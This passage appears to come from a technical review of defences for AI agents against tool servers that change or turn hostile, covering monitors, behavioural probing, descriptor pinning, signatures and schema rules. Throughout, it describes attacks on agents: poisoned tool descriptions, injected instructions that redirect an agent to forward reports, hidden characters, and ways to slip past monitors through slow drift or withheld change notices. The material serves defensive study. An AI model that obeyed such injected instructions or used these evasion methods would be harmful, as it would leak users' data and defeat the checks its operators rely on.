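TrustShiftProbe's tasks only involve retrieving information, not actions such as submitting a payment or merging code, so its 69.5% is a rate of wrong answers rather than harmful actions. An agent might check more carefully before an irreversible step, or it might act on the false value just as readily. In a smaller search test, Yang and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 each repeated plausible false results about half the time, so the weakness was not confined to small or old models. Neither study covers the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

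### How SHIELD looks for a change

SHIELD sits between the server and the model and inspects each result before the model reads it. It has no access to the correct answers, so it builds a baseline of normal behaviour from the server's earlier replies in the same session and checks later replies against that baseline in three tiers.

The first tier checks for structural oddities. It flags an empty result from a tool that used to return data, a field that has suddenly lost its value, an error about something the server found earlier, and any field name on a list of known warning signs. This check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

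The second tier uses statistics to flag numbers far outside the spread of earlier ones, new or missing fields, and unusual record counts or timing. The third gives a language model the new reply, an earlier uncompromised reply, the user's goal and the entity the agent asked about, and asks it to classify the new reply as clean, suspicious or compromised. If any tier raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the reply and gives the agent an error instead.

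These checks mostly miss genuine data about the wrong entity because it contains few anomalies. If the server looks up the wrong company's shares, the reply has the usual fields and its numbers fall in the normal range. SHIELD reduced this attack's success rate only from 90.6% to 74.0%.

The third tier is best suited to catching this because it compares the reply with what the agent asked for. But Rostamzadeh and colleagues based their headline figures on flags from the first two tiers, so the 74.0% does not measure how well the full design would perform. The third tier's extra model call might catch many of these substitutions when the reply names the wrong company, but it would have less evidence if the server also rewrote the name.

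SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest replies. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call this low, but the rate applies to each call. A task with ten honest replies would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent, and a lower chance if they cluster in certain tools.

The monitor also reduced the attack success rate much more in browser automation, from 70.6% to 26.8%, than in repository management, from 70.0% to 64.7%. Replies about repositories are long and varied, which makes "normal" harder to define.

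A more basic limit is that SHIELD needs the honest phase to learn its baseline. The tests favour SHIELD because the attacker behaves honestly before turning hostile. A server that changes between two sessions, as postmark-mcp did with a new release, would be hostile from the first call of the next session, and SHIELD would learn the altered behaviour as normal. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an immediate attack could spoil the baseline, and that a patient attacker could shift values slowly enough to keep each step below the threshold.

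*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that monitors what a server does to the machine as well as what it returns. It tests a tool with invented inputs before use, runs it in a restricted environment, and periodically compares its recent behaviour with its past behaviour. Against servers that turned malicious after several normal calls, the defence stopped 79% to 98% of attacks, depending on the model that powered it. The tests before use caught only 2% to 55% on their own, because most of these servers were still behaving normally at that point. The defence also raised false alarms on 2% to 29% of harmless servers, again depending on the model. It works best for servers on the user's own machine, because a client can't monitor what happens inside a provider's data centre.

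### Comparing a tool with its own record

*ProbeID* keeps its baseline from one session to the next. When a user approves a tool, it generates up to 512 test inputs, called probes, that fit the tool's input schema, and stores the tool's answers. Later it sends the tool a secret, random selection of those probes and measures how far the new answers are from the stored ones. It can also do this for several tools with identical descriptors to find which one the user approved.

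Before comparing two answers, the method discards fields that change for harmless reasons, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest in a standard order. Two single values have a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The distance between two records is the average over their fields, with a missing field counting as 1. For example, a contact record with one wrong field out of four has a distance of 0.25 from the original. The method compares lists the same way, item by item.

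An answer also has a status, such as success or error, and sometimes a visible change in the tool's stored state. If the distances for the output, the status and the state are a, b and c, the distance for the whole answer is

d = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

This is 0 only if all three match. Averaging over m probes gives the tool's overall distance from its record:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m.

With several candidates, the method picks the one with the smallest D, except in two cases. It abstains if even the smallest D is above a set limit, because then no candidate matches the record. It also abstains if the two smallest values are too close to tell those candidates apart. With a single candidate, only the limit applies.

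### How many probes are enough

The main theoretical result in *ProbeID* gives a number of probes that is enough to identify the right tool:

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ).

Here m is the number of probes, n is the number of tools in the registry, and k is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most n + k candidates. The symbol δ is the chance of error the user will accept. The margin γ is the smallest gap, in expected distance from the record, between the genuine tool and any candidate that behaves differently. The logarithm is natural.

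The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can differ from its expected value by chance. For one candidate, the probability that the measured D differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that this happens to any of the n + k candidates is at most n + k times that bound. If every measurement is off by less than γ/2, the genuine tool must come out nearest. Setting ε to γ/2 and requiring the total probability to be below δ gives the formula.

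With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and 10 candidates, 2/γ² is 8 and ln(400) is about 5.99, so 48 probes per candidate are enough. With 100 candidates, the logarithm rises to about 8.29, and 67 probes per candidate are enough. That is only 19 more per candidate, but the total number of calls grows from 480 to 6,700.

The margin matters far more. If an impostor differs so little that γ is 0.1, the number of probes needed for 10 candidates rises from 48 to 1,199. The formula assumes that the method always picks the nearest candidate. With the abstention rule at its theoretical settings, guaranteeing that the method returns the genuine tool instead of abstaining takes four times as many probes, or 192 instead of 48 in the first example.

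The bound also requires the genuine tool to be among the candidates, but in a rug pull the provider has altered an installed tool and the original is usually gone. The client then has one candidate and can only check whether that tool is close enough to the client's record. With all 512 probes, δ = 0.05 and a tool that always answers the same way, the theory guarantees 95% detection only for changes that move the average distance by more than about 0.12, so smaller changes may go undetected.

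### Results on stored answers

The first experiment used recorded answers from real web services. Each impostor copied a tool's description but altered its output values or dropped a field. With up to 12 probes and eight impostors per tool, the method chose the correct tool in 95.6% of 450 cases. Methods that read only descriptions were right about one time in nine, no better than guessing.

All 20 misses were ties, in which an impostor gave the same answers as the genuine tool on every available probe after the method removed the fields it ignores. But the 0.956 comes from forcing a choice in every case. When *ProbeID* applied the abstention rule with thresholds based on the theory, it reached a decision in only 69 of the 450 cases. None of those decisions was wrong, but 12 probes are far too few to allow many decisions under those thresholds.

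The elaborate distance was not essential either, as long as the method looked at behaviour. A simple test of whether two answers match exactly did just as well on these cases, and a language model that compared the answers came close at 0.950.

### Results with a working agent

For a more realistic test, the researchers gave an agent 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced each server with an altered one that had the same name and descriptors. They then repeated the agent's calls on the original servers and compared the answers to find wrong values.

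Without the check, 93 of 1,476 comparable calls returned a wrong value, and 15 of the 16 tasks received at least one. With the check, 20 of 1,159 comparable calls returned a wrong value, affecting 9 tasks, and the check refused another 102 calls. Repeating the experiment twice gave the same task counts. The check refused no calls when the servers were unaltered. With only 16 tasks, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the 95% interval for the reduction in the share of affected tasks runs from 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

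The benchmark scored every task as a success in every condition, including those where the agent had worked with false numbers. A company that judged its agent by completed tasks would therefore have seen no sign of the altered servers.

All 20 wrong values that remained came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent stored earlier under a name. The probes used made-up names with no stored matrix, so the genuine and the altered tool both replied that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts units in batches and takes a nested list of requests. The generator could produce only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the altered server got wrong. Both tools had a distance of exactly 0, and sending the same kinds of probe more often would never have exposed them. A person who understood the tools could write better probes, for example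 by storing a matrix first, but that takes work for each tool.

### What a hostile server could still do

A server can pass the check by changing only a few of its answers. *ProbeID* tested replacements that altered one answer in twenty, and the original single-candidate check accepted them on 14 of 22 local tools, even with 512 probes. A stricter version, which the researchers added after seeing the results, rejected all of them. It also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer, such as one that added a field. Someone then has to review each of these updates and record a new baseline.

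Keeping the probes secret also matters, because a server that has them in advance can answer all of them honestly. If the server can't predict the probes and answers honestly on 90% of inputs, 16 random probes will all miss the change about 19% of the time. In the agent test, the check sent every stored probe each time, so a server that logged requests could have identified them. The altered servers in these experiments did not distinguish probes from real requests.

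If a server like those in TrustShiftProbe starts returning false answers at the sixth call, a check before the fifth can't reveal it. The client would have to repeat the check during the session, and even then it could still miss a theft like the one by postmark-mcp, because it could examine only the server's answers.

### The cost of probing, and tools that write

In one run of the agent test with unaltered servers, the agent made 1,417 calls and the check made 135,111, about 95 for each agent call. Recording the original answers had taken another 76,174 calls. On the altered servers, exact matching with 32 probes per check made 8,412 calls, compared with 126,428 for the full method, and left wrong values in 8 tasks instead of 9. That advantage depends on tools always returning the same answer to the same query. Exact matching fails sooner when answers vary, as they do for a weather service.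 A full check of a weather tool took about four minutes, even with only 96 probes.

Those costs apply to tools that only read data. Each probe is a real call, so testing the invoice agent's `send_email` tool with 48 probes would send 48 emails, and testing a tool that pays bills would make real payments. *ProbeID* therefore limits probing to calls that read data or run in a sandbox, a disposable copy of the tool whose actions have no outside effect.

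A small experiment with a counter, a tool that adds 1 to a running total at each call, shows that a sandbox is also necessary for accuracy. When the researchers probed the genuine counter repeatedly in one session, the total kept rising, so the tool no longer matched its own record and the method abstained in all 30 trials. When they started a fresh copy for each round of probes, the method identified the genuine tool every time. Fresh copies also exposed a storage tool that silently ignored changes to existing entries and a tool that returned protected data without a valid password.

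The researchers could reset those servers because they ran them, but a user can't reset a database on a remote provider's machine. The provider could offer a test mode, but it would then know which calls were tests and could answer only those honestly. Remote tools that send messages or move money are therefore among the hardest to check this way, and *ProbeID* did not test any in production.

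## Pinning and hashing tool descriptors

Descriptor pinning relies on a client being able to fetch a tool's descriptor without running the tool. The client can therefore check the descriptor any number of times, even for a live tool that sends mail or pays bills, which behavioural probes can't safely test.

### How a client compares descriptors

A pinning client starts by asking the server for its tool list. Each descriptor arrives as JSON, a text format in which the order of named fields has no meaning, so the same descriptor can arrive as different strings, which would produce different hashes. The client therefore puts each descriptor into a standard form before hashing it, for example by sorting the fields alphabetically and removing the spaces between them.

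When the user approves the tool, the client stores the hash with the server's identity and the tool's name. Each time the client fetches the tool list again, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If they match, the client passes the descriptor to the model without notifying the user. If they differ, the client blocks the tool or asks the user to review the new version. If the user approves the new version, its hash replaces the stored one.

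The standard form determines which changes alter the hash. Socket, a company that monitors software packages, shows the hashing code that Vercel added to its AI SDK. The code sorts named fields but leaves lists in their original order. If a server listed the same required arguments in a different order, the tool would get a new hash even though it accepted the same calls.

Removing too much when standardising a descriptor is more dangerous than removing too little, because it can hide a change that the model will read. *toolprint*, a Python package for hashing descriptors, standardises their structure but never their wording. If someone replaces the "e" in "transfer" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, the hash changes, although a person reading the text would probably see no difference.

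A client that stores only a hash can't show the user what changed, because the old text can't be recovered from the hash. The client can instead store the whole approved descriptor. It can also hash the description, input schema and annotations separately, as *toolprint* does, so that a mismatch at least shows which part changed.

### One tool, four changes

Suppose the contacts server in the invoice example offers a tool called `find_contact`. Its description is "Find a person's email address", and its input schema accepts one argument, `name`. When the user approves the tool, the client hashes the whole descriptor and stores the hash, A. Each row of the table starts from that approved version, and B stands for any hash other than A.

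| What the provider changes | New hash | What the client does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the input schema before the description instead of after it | A | Lets the tool through |
| Rewrites the description as "Find a person's email address or phone number" | B | Blocks the tool or asks the user |
| Adds an optional argument, `company` | B | Blocks the tool or asks the user |
| Changes the code to return a different accountant's address, and leaves the descriptor alone | A | Lets the tool through |

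The new description and the new argument are both harmless, but the client stops them because it cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. It lets through the altered code, which is the only harmful change in the table. The postmark-mcp update was this kind of change.

*SchemaCaps* tested pinning with a server for sending reports, whose inbox contained an injected instruction to forward the reports to an outside address. Pinning blocked all four attacks that depended on a wider input schema, but it also interrupted the user over a harmless new argument for a report's priority. The attack succeeded when the server changed its behaviour but kept the same schema. The agent was a script that always obeyed the injection, so the tests show whether the client stops a call but not how often a real model would attempt one.

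### Trust in the first version

Pinning depends on "trust on first use", which Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* page describes as recording a fingerprint at the first connection and checking every later connection against it. If the first version is hostile, its hash becomes the approved one and all later checks pass. The number-adding tool that Invariant Labs used against Cursor contained harmful instructions from the start, so pinning alone would have preserved them.

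Trail of Bits built mcp-context-protector to make the first use of a server a deliberate decision. It is a wrapper that passes messages between an application and an MCP server. According to Trail of Bits' beta announcement, *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), the wrapper blocks everything a new server sends to the application, including tool descriptions, until the user has reviewed it.

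The user reads the descriptions in a separate command-line program and can also have a guardrail, software that looks for injected instructions, check them. Attackers can use terminal control codes to hide text on the screen, so the program makes these codes visible by replacing the character that begins each one. This doesn't reveal the invisible text characters in Rashidi's experiment, which are a different kind of character. The protection still depends on the quality of the review, and a busy user may approve a long description without reading it.

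Other systems require no review. *Tool Definition Pinning* documents an adapter that sits in the same position but treats the first tool list it receives in each session as the approved baseline. The adapter can catch a change during a session, but operators accept legitimate upgrades by starting a new session, and this also admits malicious changes. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the server supplied its hostile description the second time it was launched, so a session that began then would have adopted that description as its baseline.

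### What published systems compare, and when

According to its documentation, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* wrapper compares the tools' descriptions and input schemas and the server's general instructions to the model, ignoring the order of tools and parameters. It withholds any tool whose description or parameters change, and blocks the whole server if the server's instructions change.

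The wrapper identifies a server by its web address or launch command, not by the name the user gave it. This avoids the weakness Check Point found in Cursor, which tied approval to the name. But a command that launches the newest release of a package doesn't change between releases, so the wrapper treats it as the same server even though the code has changed.

The wrapper runs its comparison when it connects to the server and again when the server sends notice that its tools have changed. Trail of Bits writes that no new text can reach the model without manual approval. This describes the design, and the company reports no test against a server that changes its tools without sending the notice, though an attacker who controls the server would have good reason to withhold it.

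The record of approvals also needs protection, because the wrapper keeps it in a file on the user's machine and treats any configuration in that file as approved. A program that could edit the file could therefore approve a server. The prototype in *SchemaCaps* signs each decision and links it to the previous one with a hash, which makes later tampering detectable.

Invariant Labs released mcp-scan in April 2025, ten days after its first report on tool poisoning. The program connects to each server the user has configured, retrieves the tools' descriptions, checks them for malicious instructions and uses hashes to detect changes since the last scan. According to *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), it connects to servers only when the user runs the command. A provider could therefore change a description after one scan and restore it before the next, and the hashes would still match. Trail of Bits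 notes that the program later gained a proxy mode, which checks traffic as it passes but runs as a process the user has to start separately.

*SchemaCaps* found that mcp-scan's pinning also hashed only the description, not the rest of the descriptor, so in the example above it would have flagged the rewritten description and missed the new argument. It also used MD5, an older hash function for which cryptographers can construct two different inputs with the same hash. Version 0.4.6 removed the pinning feature. The program is now Snyk's *Agent Scan*, which looks for prompt injection, tool poisoning and other weaknesses in tools and agent configurations. It can find a description that looks malicious, but it has no earlier version to compare it with.

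An example in the documentation of FastMCP, a Python library for building Model Context Protocol servers, has the opposite gap. It hashes a tool's identifier and input schema but not its description. That would catch the new `company` argument, but a provider could add hidden instructions to the description without changing the hash. A developer who copied the example to defend against tool poisoning would miss changes to the part of the descriptor that published attacks have mostly used.

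Vercel's detector covers more, since it hashes a tool's title, description and input schema together. It doesn't cover annotations, so a provider could start labeling a tool read-only without changing its hash. One function computes the hashes, and a second compares two sets of them and returns lists of added, removed and changed tools. The application's developer has to call both, store the approved hashes and decide how to handle any differences.

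| System | What it compares | When | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mcp-context-protector | Server instructions, descriptions, input schemas | On connecting, and on notice of a change | Documentation |
| mcp-scan, up to version 0.4.5 | Descriptions | When the user runs a scan | Source code and an outside test |
| Vercel's detector | Titles, descriptions, input schemas | When the application calls it | Source code and an outside test |
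| Session adapter | Descriptions, input schemas, tools added or removed | At each listing within a session | Documentation |
| FastMCP example | Identifiers, input schemas | When the developer runs it | Source code |

A new tool has no stored hash, so a client that checked only the tools it already knew would miss it. A single new tool with a poisoned descriptor can misdirect the agent's use of the approved ones. Providers add tools often, and *SchemaCaps* counted 907 additions between successive releases of the servers it sampled. The wrapper from Trail of Bits blocks new tools until the user approves them, and the session adapter counts both new and missing tools as drift. Vercel's detector lists additions separately, so the developer has to decide whether to treat them as seriously as changes.

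Trail of Bits recommends that organisations with frequently updated servers have security engineers review changes centrally to limit alert fatigue. None of these projects has published a trial showing how well users or engineers can tell hostile changes from routine ones.

### A gate that checks its hash at start-up

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a gate for tools built on web services. For each tool, the operator stores a contract that specifies the acceptable arguments, permissions and effects. The contract also contains the SHA-256 hash of an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of a web service. The gate hashes the file's exact bytes without first converting it to a standard form, so even an added blank line causes a mismatch.

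Gupta tested the gate on 35 unsafe and 10 safe synthetic cases. It detected all 35 unsafe cases, blocking 29, holding three for review and letting three through with a warning. It let all 10 safe cases through. A simpler version that checked only whether the arguments matched the input schema detected eight of the 35 unsafe cases.

None of the 35 faults was a hash mismatch, so the perfect score isn't evidence that hashing works. The results stayed the same when Gupta switched off the hash check. The gate's nine other checks compare each request with the contract, and the faults were of the kinds those checks look for, such as a request that names the wrong tool or lacks a required permission. The test therefore shows that the gate applies its own rules correctly. Gupta doesn't present the score as an estimate of performance on real traffic.

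In a separate, smaller test of the hash check, Gupta edited an OpenAPI file while the gate was running, and the gate's decisions did not change. After a restart, the gate detected the mismatch and blocked the affected tools. It compares hashes only at start-up and reuses the result for every request, so an edit could go unnoticed for weeks if the service runs that long without a restart.

Restarting more often would not let the gate detect provider drift. The file it hashes is the operator's own copy, which it doesn't compare with the live service. If the provider changes the service and nobody touches the file, the hash still matches. The check can still reveal that someone has altered or mistakenly replaced the approved file. The gate also only returns a decision, which other software has to enforce. In the test, no call went to a real tool.

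### Between the check and the call

Even a client that hashes every new tool list leaves a gap between the check and the call, because the call doesn't identify the descriptor the model read. A provider can send the approved descriptor, wait for the client to accept it, and handle the next call with different code.

Checking more often shortens the gap. The session adapter, for instance, ignores saved tool lists and asks the server for a current one, because a comparison with a saved copy could miss a recent change. The prototype in *SchemaCaps* also checks each call, comparing the arguments with the approved input schema and refusing any that don't fit. An agent therefore can't use an argument that the provider added after the user's approval. Neither measure shows what the server does with a call that looks the same as before.

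*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) ties approval to a single exact action. Once a policy check has approved a change, the system issues a signed permission containing the arguments, the target and the hash of the tool's descriptor. A gateway, not the agent, holds the password for the target and confirms that the call matches the permission before sending it. If someone has substituted a different descriptor or altered an argument since approval, the gateway refuses the call.

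In tests, the gateway rejected altered requests before they used up the permission. But the tests used a mock target and descriptors that the operator loaded from files at start-up, so they didn't involve a provider changing its tool. When He and Yu gave the system a deliberately lax policy, it authorised a harmful action. The signed permission ensures that the call sent matches the one approved, even if it should not have been approved.

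A developer can also keep the provider's current tool definitions from reaching the model. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a program that copies a server's tool definitions into the application's own source code. The model receives this copy, which changes only when a developer updates it, but tool calls still go to the live server.

Vercel writes that this prevents prompt injection through tool descriptions, but it only keeps out later changes to them. If the first copy contains an injection, a code reviewer has to catch it. The copy can also become wrong. In the GitHub example, a model still using the old description would have no indication that the default visibility of new repositories had changed, whereas a client that compared the live descriptor with its pinned copy would at least have detected the new text.

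### What a signature adds

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the keyholder signed exactly that data. A stored hash can reveal a change after approval but can't show where the first version came from, which a signature can do if the client has the right public key.

MCP doesn't require signatures. According to the NSA, the protocol relies on encrypting the connection and doesn't itself check whether messages are intact. The agency recommends signing sensitive messages and adding expiry times and protection against replay, the resending of old messages. Without an expiry time, an old signature stays valid, and an attacker could present a withdrawn version of a tool as current.

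Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP in which providers sign their descriptors and give each one a version number. The client first checks the signature and rejects the tool if it is invalid. It then looks for an earlier approval:

- If there is none, or if the version number is higher than the approved one, the client asks the user.
- If the version number is the same, the client compares hashes and asks the user again if they differ.
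- If the version number is lower, the client follows a local policy, which may be to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.

After an approval, the client stores the new version number and hash. In a rug pull by the provider, the signature check passes because the provider holds the key and can sign a hostile descriptor. The later steps, which amount to ordinary pinning, alert the user to the change. The signature helps when someone without the key alters a descriptor in transit or tries to impersonate the provider.

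If the client had required a signature from Postmark, the postmark-mcp package would have failed at the first installation, because its developer had no connection with the company. But if the client had accepted whatever key came with the package, the developer could have validly signed all fifteen clean releases and the malicious one. Someone who stole an honest provider's key could also sign a malicious release in that provider's name.

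Descriptor checks can also miss changes to a tool's server code, as Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull shows. A user approves a wallpaper tool, and the provider later changes the code on the server so that it searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. The tool keeps its old version number. If the descriptor also stays the same, the signature remains valid, the hash matches and the client does not ask the user to approve the tool again.

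The proposal lets the signed descriptor include a hash of the service's OpenAPI file, so that a change to the published interface would require a new version. But a tool's code can start copying documents without any change to that interface, and the client relies on the provider to supply a truthful hash. The proposal also has tools declare the permissions they need. These declarations could limit the damage if something outside the tool enforces them, but they don't by themselves stop the code from reading a file.

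Bhatt and colleagues built a version of the extension for MCP's Python library, which shows that developers can implement it. They didn't run attacks against it, so their conclusion that it "effectively mitigates" tool poisoning and rug pulls rests on the design. The closest measurement comes from Jamshidi and colleagues, who found a modest drop in unsafe calls when they added signed descriptors to their simulated company assistant.

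Unlike pinning, signing also requires providers and clients to cooperate. Providers have to manage secret keys, clients need a reliable way to get the public ones, and both have to adopt the new format. Trail of Bits gives this as a reason for building a wrapper that works with existing applications and servers, although it thinks the extension could be a robust long-term solution if enough of them adopted it.

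### Checking who runs the server

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, uses signatures to establish which server a client is talking to. In this scheme, ATSA, a server publishes a short signed statement at a fixed web address. The statement names the server, its publisher, and the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle. The client checks the signature against public keys that the operator installed in advance. It also checks that the key has not expired, that the signer is allowed to vouch for that class of data, and, if the statement lists permitted hosts, that the connection is to one of them.

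For each admitted server, the operator writes a closed list of allowed tool names, and the client refuses any other name before sending anything over the network. For Google's Gmail server, the list might include searching messages and creating drafts. If the server later added a tool that deleted the whole mailbox, the agent couldn't call it, even if an injected instruction told it to.

Metere, whose company ships the system, had a language model generate attacks on both parts. The client refused all 27,025 distinct disguised tool names and all 14,378 distinct forged statements. These large numbers add less evidence than they seem to, because a correctly written program would refuse every attempt. The client accepts only names that exactly match the list, and the model had no secret key to produce a valid signature. A smaller set of adversarial tests was more informative because it exposed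 a flaw in how an earlier version tied a statement to particular hosts.

A live test with Gmail covered only part of the design, because Google publishes no signed statement of this kind. The system relied instead on the signed description of its own Gmail connector, the software that links the agent to Google's server. The client sent a permitted call to Google and refused a tool that wasn't on the list. This shows that the list works with a real provider, but not that a provider would publish and maintain the signed statement.

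The statement contains no tool descriptions or input schemas, and the list contains only names. A permitted tool for creating drafts would therefore stay permitted even if its provider hid instructions in its description or added an argument. Metere treats changes after admission as a separate problem and leaves it to other controls to stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer.

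## Which changes should need a new approval

Once a client can detect a changed descriptor, it needs a rule for when to request the user's approval. Under full pinning, it requests approval after every change. Under a compatibility rule, it does so only when calls that used to work would now fail. Programmers often use the same test to judge whether an update is safe to install. *SchemaCaps*, from November 2026, argues that the client should instead request approval when an update gives the agent more power than the user approved.

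### An update that broke nothing

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which accepts any text. Shells, such as Command Prompt and PowerShell on Windows, are programs that interpret typed commands.

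Every call written for the old version still works in the new one, so a client that checked only compatibility would keep the user's approval. But suppose the user approved the tool with a rule, written for Command Prompt, that blocks deletion commands such as `del`. The agent can now choose PowerShell and delete the same files with `Remove-Item`. The rule is still in force but doesn't block that command, because its author had no reason to list it.

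The change looks like an ordinary feature, and Desktop Commander presents it in the release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, as a convenience for people who switch between shells. It loosened security, although the same release also began blocking some dangerous commands by default.

### Non-amplification

*SchemaCaps* calls an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. The `shell` argument qualifies, as does a web address that receives notifications. A page number does not. An update is non-amplifying if it gives the agent no new choice on anything authority-bearing:

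π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S].

Here S is the input schema the user approved and S′ is the new one. Brackets around a schema denote the set of all calls it accepts. K is the list of items to watch, which are the authority-bearing arguments and any fields that a schema accepts without naming them. The projection π_K takes each accepted call and keeps only the values of the items in K. Since ⊆ means "lies within", the formula means that every combination of watched values the new schema allows was already possible under the old one.

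An argument that the agent omits counts as having the default declared in the schema or, if there is none, the special value ⊥, which means that the server decides. Under Desktop Commander's old schema, `shell` could only be ⊥. The new schema also allows any text, which the old one did not, so the update amplifies.

Compatibility requires the opposite containment, [S] ⊆ [S′], because every call that was valid under the old schema must remain valid under the new one. An update that only widens a schema therefore always passes a compatibility check, however much power it adds.

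The definition compares combinations of arguments because arguments can depend on each other. Suppose a tool requires either an `id` or a `full_path`, and a new version requires neither. The old version already let a call omit either argument, but the new version also lets a call omit both, which leaves the server to choose the target.

The client keeps its own list of harmless arguments and never relies on the provider's claims about which ones are harmless. It treats any argument missing from the list as authority-bearing. The list is empty by default, so all arguments are initially treated this way, and a hostile provider gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument an innocent name.

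### The rule, check by check

When a provider publishes a new descriptor, the client runs these checks in order and suspends the tool if one fails:

1. The server has the same launch command and reported name as before.
2. Nobody has newly marked one of the tool's arguments as harmless in the client's list.
3. The tool's annotations have not become riskier, for example by dropping a read-only label.
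4. If the input schema is unchanged, the tool keeps its approval and the client stops here. Edits to a description or title therefore pass.
5. The old schema has no conditions linking arguments, as with `id` and `full_path`. If it has any, the client cannot safely check arguments one at a time, so it asks.
6. No watched argument is new, newly optional or newly able to hold an explicit "null". None has a different default, and none has disappeared after being required or having a default. The tool has not started to accept unnamed fields.
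7. For each watched argument, the new set of accepted values lies within the old one.

If the tool passes, the client records the new schema as the approved one without notifying the user. If it fails, the client hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it until the user approves the new version, tightens the restrictions or rejects it. The client also restores the tool if a later release is no wider than the approved schema.

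The table compares the rules on five changes, with SchemaCaps in its default setting.

| Change | Full pinning | Schema-only pinning | Compatibility | SchemaCaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description reworded | Asks | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Optional `shell` argument added | Asks | Asks | Silent | Asks |
| Existing optional argument becomes required | Asks | Asks | Asks | Silent |
| New required argument added | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
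| Code changed behind the same descriptor | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The researchers staged four attacks that depended on a wider schema, using the same report-sending server as in their pinning tests. A client with the compatibility rule let all four through. The SchemaCaps default stopped all four but, like pinning, interrupted the user over a harmless `priority` argument. When the researchers marked `priority` as harmless in advance, the client stopped the attacks without that interruption.

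One of the attacks took two updates: the provider first made a tool accept unnamed fields, then named one of them. The second update allowed nothing new, because the tool already accepted that field. SchemaCaps catches this attack at the first update. A variant of SchemaCaps that guessed which arguments carry authority from their names missed a different attack, in which an `env` argument was no longer limited to a test environment.

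The agent was the same instruction-following script used in the pinning tests, so these results don't show how often a real model would exploit a wider schema.

### What each rule would have cost

The researchers checked how often real updates widen a tool, using the official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded third-party servers on npm. They installed up to 20 releases per package, all published between January 2025 and September 2026, and retrieved the tool list from each. This worked for 604 releases of 39 servers. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed from one release to the next.

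Of those changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of the 580 widened some accepted input. Many of the 412 may be trivial, because the default setting counts every argument as authority-bearing. To find the ones that matter, the researchers used the name-based method, which flagged 84 changes, and then labelled arguments by hand. They confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 that the method had missed, so at least 76 compatible changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument. Two of the paper's authors labelled the arguments and a third settled disagreements, so the count reflects their own idea of authority.

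All 84 flagged changes were in six third-party servers, and two of those servers accounted for 62. One of the two, which automates mobile devices, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. Across repeated resamples of the packages, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The study shows that popular servers do gain power through compatible updates, but it does not establish how common this is elsewhere, and it did not cover servers that providers run remotely.

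The researchers also counted how often each rule would have required a new approval. Every rule also requires approval for newly added tools, of which there were 907.

| Rule | Requests about existing tools | Requests including new tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full pinning | 2,004 | 2,911 |
| Schema-only pinning | 1,197 | 2,104 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 1,552 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 1,524 |

SchemaCaps needs only 28 more approval requests than the compatibility rule, but the two rules require approval for different changes. The compatibility rule lets all 412 widenings through without approval and requires it for changes that only narrow a tool. A narrowing may make an old call fail, which the agent will usually notice, but it gives nobody new power. The compatibility rule therefore requires approval for the wrong updates if the goal is to protect users.

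On existing tools, SchemaCaps needs 68% fewer approval requests than full pinning and 46% fewer than schema-only pinning, but the reductions are only 47% and 26% when new tools are included. These figures also count tools rather than interruptions, so they may overstate the saving for the user. A client could show the update to all 37 mobile-automation tools on one screen, and the user would then face far fewer decisions under any of these rules.

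A simpler rule gives results similar to those of SchemaCaps. The client skips approval only if every call the new schema accepts was already valid under the old one. This rule produces 693 approval requests. It does not request approval for 22 changes that SchemaCaps would ask about, seven of which SchemaCaps classifies as widenings and 15 of which it cannot decide.

### What the proof covers

The researchers used Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that a series of silent approvals cannot add up to a widening. If the user approved S₀ and the client silently accepted each later schema up to Sₙ, then

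π_K[Sₙ] ⊆ … ⊆ π_K[S₁] ⊆ π_K[S₀],

so the latest schema lies within the one the user saw. The result still holds if the client restricts the permitted values further. The proof also covers the shortcut of checking arguments one at a time when nothing links them.

The proof assumes that each containment in the chain is true. Ordinary software has to check this for real schemas, and the researchers tested that software but did not prove it correct. No program can decide containment correctly for every schema. An existing checker, jsonsubschema, wrongly accepted 37 of 314 test pairs in which the new schema did not lie within the old one. After the researchers added a correction and a random search for counterexamples, it accepted none of the 314, though it returned "unknown" for 17.

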